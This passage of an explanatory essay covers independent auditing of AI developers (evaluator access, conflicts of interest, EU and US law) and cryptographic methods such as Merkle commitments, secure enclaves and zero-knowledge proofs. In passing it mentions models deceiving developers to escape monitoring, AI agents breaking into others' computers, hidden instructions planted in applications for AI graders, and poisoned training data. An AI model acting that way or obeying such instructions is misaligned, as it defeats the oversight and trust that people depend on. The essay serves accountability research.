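Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the list of approved names. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. Having just lost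 their jobs, they are not neutral witnesses, but whoever was right, employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less to an evaluator. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over publication | What readers get |
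|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, spring 2026 | Raw traces and other internal information | Approval of non-public evidence | A report that notes any important cuts |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto, and cuts to any part | The whole review |
| METR inside Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Cuts to non-public information | The conclusions, without most of the best evidence |
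| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, raw traces, selected tests and records | Cuts to non-public information, and no results on internal-only models | A report on released models, still to come |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Cuts to confidential information, and limits on using what staff say | Two reports, still to come |

Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, to describe the conditions it worked under, so readers will be able to compare its audit with others. But the terms Transluce has published lack the time limit on redactions that the forum asked for in its open letter. A company would give up little by agreeing to a time limit, because technical secrets in this industry go out of date quickly.

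*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level involves auditing particular systems over a limited period. The highest involves continuous verification that would work even if the company was trying to deceive the auditors, and might be good enough to support an international treaty.

OpenAI's pilots rank near the bottom of this scale because they last six weeks to four months and cover selected material. METR's new access at Anthropic could rank higher if it lasts and extends to the whole organisation. None of the arrangements comes close to the highest level. In all of them, evaluators rely heavily on records that the company keeps and could have changed, and generally have no independent way to find out what it didn't show them.

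### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges thinks that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He points out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

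Criticism of the social ties is fair, though METR deserves some credit for disclosing them. They are hard to avoid while only a few hundred people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those people have studied or worked together. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports counts only a little in its favour, because a reviewer can criticise a company's reasoning and still accept its conclusion too easily. In all the reviews described here, METR agreed that the risk was low, possibly because the risk really was low.

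Gyges's point about revocable access is stronger, because even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic may hope to be invited back. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors for findings it dislikes, so Amodei's comparison to bank supervision works only once a law stops the company from dismissing its evaluators.

AI companies pay some outside auditors but not others. METR took no money from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but used the company's models for free. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing and office costs. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

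An auditor can have a financial interest even if the company it audits pays it nothing. Apollo also markets Watcher, a monitoring product, so it could benefit if companies decided they needed more monitoring. Under its published statement of norms, Apollo Research removes individuals from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review, but that doesn't address Apollo's own interests. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is a good sign that it wants to stay independent. Still, an evaluator is in an awkward position if it might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates.

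If all the large developers paid into a common fund, and an independent body used it to appoint evaluators, companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly or choose them. Evaluators would still need access, which only the company or a law can grant.

### Do companies act on the findings?

Companies do change their reports during outside reviews. Anthropic revised both its February report on automated research and its report on Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing them, and METR (2026) assessed the original and revised versions of the Opus 4.6 report separately. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic changed its practices. In May, METR recommended a larger staff survey with finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. In October, METR's reviewers found a different part of the next risk report far from adequate.

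The two reviews covered different risks, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic ignored the advice. But a company can correct a miscounted survey response in an afternoon, while rebuilding a weak monitoring system might take months and delay a product. An auditor who returns should begin with the previous recommendations and ask for evidence that the company has carried out each one. Without a second visit, outsiders will know that the company thanked the auditor and published a better document, but not whether it made the harder changes.

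### What the law compels

These arrangements all rest on contracts or promises, and even governments sometimes depend on developers' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government but has no legal power to demand them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to new models from either company.

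Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company and, if those aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. For these evaluations, it can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

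The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate models, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. A university or charity that wants to audit a model can't use the Act to get access, and confidentiality rules limit what officials can publish about their findings. The Act could therefore make models safer, but a hospital that rents one may still learn little about it.

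Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose serious risks. The companies choose the evaluators, and they can skip this testing if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires documentation from large developers. They must publish a safety framework, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When they release a new model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

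Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition is narrow: theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AI agents could therefore break into another company's computers without triggering a report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so independent auditors can't read them.

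New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Like California's law, it gives the state information but doesn't give auditors access. New York City's hiring law does require an independent audit, but it puts the duty on the employer, who may have little power over the vendor.

Congress could override much of this. Its proposed FRONTIER Act had not become law when Anthropic circulated its own variation in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than no federal law, because it would replace so many state rules. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the draft better, and that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California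 passed.

None of these laws would give the hospital's auditor access to the assistant's logs or the list of documents it searches. The hospital has to secure that access in its contract, and it should negotiate this before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

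## Can an auditor verify claims without the vendor giving up its secrets?

The vendor might refuse to give the hospital that access, because its index and instructions are most of what it has to sell. They could still agree on a way for an auditor to check particular claims while seeing little or none of the underlying material.

| Method | What it can prove | What the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
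|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room or restricted interface | Whatever the auditor finds in the material on show | That the vendor is showing the real material | Staff time |
| Published fingerprint of a document collection | A document was in the collection and hasn't changed since | That the product uses this collection | People to read the sampled documents |
| Secure hardware | A particular model got a particular score | The maker of the chip | About 48 times normal in a 2025 prototype |
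| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model gave a particular answer | The mathematics and the software | Roughly 70 to 95 times normal computing time in a 2026 prototype |

### Rooms and restricted interfaces

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor reads the secret material on the vendor's premises and leaves with notes that both sides have checked. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including access to only the files a task requires, a record of every file opened, and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' devices. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, or having an AI system summarise it. I am wary of AI summaries because METR's AI readers sometimes reported nonexistent differences between transcripts, and in this case no outsider could compare the summary with the original.

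In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site testing was the preferred format but was unfeasible at the time. The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that large companies can do it. A vendor with fifteen employees may find it harder to spare someone to sit with the auditor.

A restricted research interface, which Bucknall and Trager explored in 2023, does something similar for the model itself. The auditor sends in a calculation, the vendor's computers run it on the model, and the auditor gets the result without holding the parameters. For example, the auditor could train a classifier on the hospital assistant's activations to see whether they register the warfarin interaction, and take away only the classifier's accuracy. The vendor can also cap the amount of data that leaves. A ten-megabyte cap would prevent anyone from copying out a large model's parameters, which fill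 hundreds of gigabytes, but it may not protect a trade secret, which can be short enough to fit in one sentence.

Both arrangements depend on the vendor's honesty. A vendor could run the auditor's calculation on a different model, as the simulated developer did in Goyal's experiments, or withhold embarrassing documents from the reading room.

### A fingerprint for a million documents

A vendor can make such substitutions harder by committing to its material before it knows what the auditor will ask for. To do this, it uses a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Once the vendor publishes a file's hash, it can't replace the file without detection.

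A Merkle tree extends this to a whole collection. Suppose the assistant's knowledge base holds one million documents. The vendor adds a random string to each document, so that outsiders can't test guesses about its contents, and hashes the result. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000 hashes, and repeats this until only one is left. That takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, just over a million. The vendor publishes this last hash, called the root hash.

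The auditor now picks document 618,204 at random. The vendor hands over the document, its random string and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the document with its string, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes and hashes again, then repeats this with each of the others. The final result should match the published root. If the vendor has altered a single word of the document, it won't match. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other documents.

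By the rule of three, if 300 randomly drawn documents contain no defects, the auditor can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. The auditor must draw the sample after the vendor publishes the root, using a source of randomness that neither side controls, such as a public lottery. An ordinary computer can build the tree quickly, so most of the time goes to reading. At ten minutes a document, a pharmacist would need 50 hours to read all 300.

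Random draws are likely to miss rare errors. If 50 of the million documents contain a dangerous error, 300 draws have a 1.5% chance of including one. A vendor could also dilute the collection with harmless pages. Suppose 100,000 documents matter and 5% of them are out of date. Three hundred draws would almost certainly include some of the outdated ones. But if the vendor adds 900,000 pages that the assistant never uses, the rate falls to 0.5%, and 300 draws have a 22% chance of including none. The auditor can avoid this dilution by sampling from the passages that the assistant retrieved for real questions.

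### A private test on a private model

Auditors have secrets too, because a vendor that sees the test questions can train on them. Secure hardware lets both sides keep their material hidden. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it or interfere with the program inside. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Outsiders can use this signature to check which program is running.

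Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this technology:

1. The protected environment starts from published software, and both sides check its signature.
2. The vendor sends its model and the auditor sends the questions and marking program, all encrypted.
3. The environment runs the test and releases only the final score.
4. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.

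Users can later question the model in another protected environment, which signs each answer and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. This ties the audit score to the answers people receive, but only if the vendor serves all its customers this way.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's cloud. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but according to its table, that figure is for an ordinary processor without the protection. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues thought that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

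Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found attacks on several such systems. Running the audit on chips from different makers would make the scores harder to fake but the model easier to steal. Suppose there are three makers, each with an independent 5% chance that somebody has broken its protection. A forger would need to break all three to fake matching scores, and the chance of that is one in 8,000. But breaking any one is enough to steal the model, and the chance of that rises from 5% to 14%.

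Compression was another problem because it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The environment can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike, so a vendor could hold a valid certificate for a model that its customers don't use.

Others have tried or proposed similar systems. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, used secure hardware for evaluations earlier, but Schnabl and colleagues say its system lacked generality and reproducibility. Charnock and colleagues say that secure enclaves, as these environments are also called, require all parties to be online at once. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the idea to software that scores grant applications. Applicants may hide instructions to the model in the text they submit, which is a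 risk with hiring software too.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, and the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The vendor's software turns each step into equations. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2, for example, it shows that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. Proving a language model's answer requires an enormous number of these equations.

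The vendor's software commits to all the numbers and encodes the equations as polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*³ + 2*x*. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of *x*) have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the auditor's software compares them at one random point out of *N*, a false calculation passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, that is about one in 2 × 10³¹. Real systems combine many such checks and add random numbers to hide the vendor's numbers.

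*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. The vendor publishes a hash of its model's weights and proves that the model with this hash gave each answer, so anyone can add up the score. The largest language model in the paper had just 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. Proving 300 one-token answers one after another would have taken almost ten days, although checking each proof took less than three seconds.

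In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but in November Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, 1.6 million times as many as South's model. One GPU processes about 111 tokens a second. At that speed, 300 questions of 1,024 tokens with one-token answers would take about 45 minutes, as long as South's system needed for a single token.

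FlashProve keeps the weights secret, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). By default it checks only one token per proof, while Solberg's system covers a whole reply. Solberg's system proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models that are already public. A hospital could use it to confirm that a hosting company runs the open model it advertises, whereas the statistical tests described earlier can only detect suspicious differences.

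Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or the number of users, so there isn't one exact calculation to prove. FlashProve's version ranked a different next token first from the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another, and for Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B the figure was 13.7%. Many of these differences may be harmless, since two of Solberg's other models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the vendor would have to sell the whole-number version for the proof to cover the model customers use.

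*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the ordinary model as it is and checking random parts of its calculation, allowing for small rounding differences. This also covers the hidden system prompt. The guarantee is looser, however, because at the default settings a vendor could skip just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

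Spot checks can take very little computing time if the vendor is willing to reveal some of the model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the vendor commits to the intermediate numbers from a model's run by building a Merkle tree over them, then reveals a few. Each check also reveals the weights along the sampled path. Committing to a run of a seven-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds.

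### Proving what went into training

A vendor can use the same mathematics to prove claims about its training data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the vendor commits to its dataset, proves each training step, and commits to the finished weights. An auditor can then ask any question that a program can answer, such as whether an image in the dataset closely resembles a photographer's work. The vendor runs the program on the hidden data and proves the result.

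The system, ZkAudit, handled small image classifiers and film recommenders. Proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Proving one pass through 15,557 skin photographs would take between nine days and two months on one machine. A copyright check on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the parts of the calculation that the method covers takes 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens, plus the time to commit to the weights. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to prove those parts for a trillion tokens of training text. For now, an auditor of a large model would have to settle for checking a random sample of steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the field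 as only beginning to build prototypes.

ZkAudit lets the vendor start with a public model that somebody else trained, and the proof doesn't cover that model's training data. A photographer could get a valid proof that none of her pictures were in the vendor's dataset, even though the public model had trained on all of them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't detect poisoned data, meaning data altered to make the model misbehave. A proof would still be valid if the vendor had trained on such data.

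### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the hospital assistant's vendor has published a root hash for its documents and a proof that its model scored 98%. The assistant could still tell a doctor that clarithromycin is safe to take with warfarin. The vendor may have a second index, containing the withdrawn guideline, that the root hash doesn't cover. It may have proved the score of one model and sold another. A verified evaluation is also "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues put it, and the test may have counted answers as correct even if they left out the risk of bleeding.

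The product also includes parts outside the model. Song's proofs don't cover whether outside tools return true information, or what separate models do when they summarise reasoning or filter answers. A valid proof could therefore describe a draft that the filter later changed.

| Gap | What could narrow it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor left documents out of the tree | Tracing a random sample of real answers back to the tree | Documents that no sampled answer used |
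| The vendor serves a different model | Surprise demands for proof of real answers | Cases in which both models give the same answer |
| The vendor deleted awkward logs | The hospital's own record of its questions | Faults that leave no mark in either record |
| The test measured the wrong thing | Experts who examine the questions and marking rules | Disagreement about what counts as an error |

South and colleagues suggest that auditors make surprise demands for proof that an answer came from the real model. If a vendor sends a tenth of all questions to a cheaper model, 30 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one of those questions. However, when answers are short, the cheaper model may give the same answer as the real one four times out of five, and the vendor can then rerun the question on the real model and produce a valid proof. Only 2% of all answers would then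 reveal the substitution, and the auditor would need about 150 challenges to have a 95% chance of catching one.

Logs are most useful when two parties keep them. If the hospital's log contains 40,000 questions sent in March and the vendor's contains only 38,500, someone has to explain the difference. The vendor should also publish a new root hash for its log and documents every day. If it published one only before an audit, it could alter the records beforehand.

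Hashing can't prove that a second index doesn't exist, so the vendor should also have to sign a statement that the committed collection is complete, with a penalty if the statement is false. If cheating saves the vendor $1 million and an inspection has a one-in-twenty chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Twenty independent inspections would raise the chance of exposure to 64%, and a penalty of about $1.6 million would then be enough.

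### Objections from both sides

Vendors can reasonably object that these methods don't hide everything, since ZkAudit and South's system both reveal the model's general design. The methods also take skilled staff and computing power away from the product, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the privacy tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. A vendor's lawyers may also dislike commitments because a dated root hash makes it much harder to dispute later what the knowledge base contained.

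An auditor who gets only a score from a sealed test can't look further, for example by reading the wrong answers and noticing that they all involve brand names. The marking program could release those answers, but both sides would have to agree on this beforehand, and the vendor may worry that the program will leak parts of the model. The software can also have bugs. FlashProve's designers used a proof checker to verify the protocol, according to Solberg, but they only tested the programs that carry it out.

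*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography, sampling for products that answer questions constantly, and secure hardware where everyone trusts the chip maker. The hospital could start with something less demanding than any model proof. A daily root hash, the hospital's own copy of the questions and answers, and a supervised search of the index would be enough to show whether the assistant retrieved the withdrawn guideline, as long as the contract requires the vendor to trace any answer the hospital picks.
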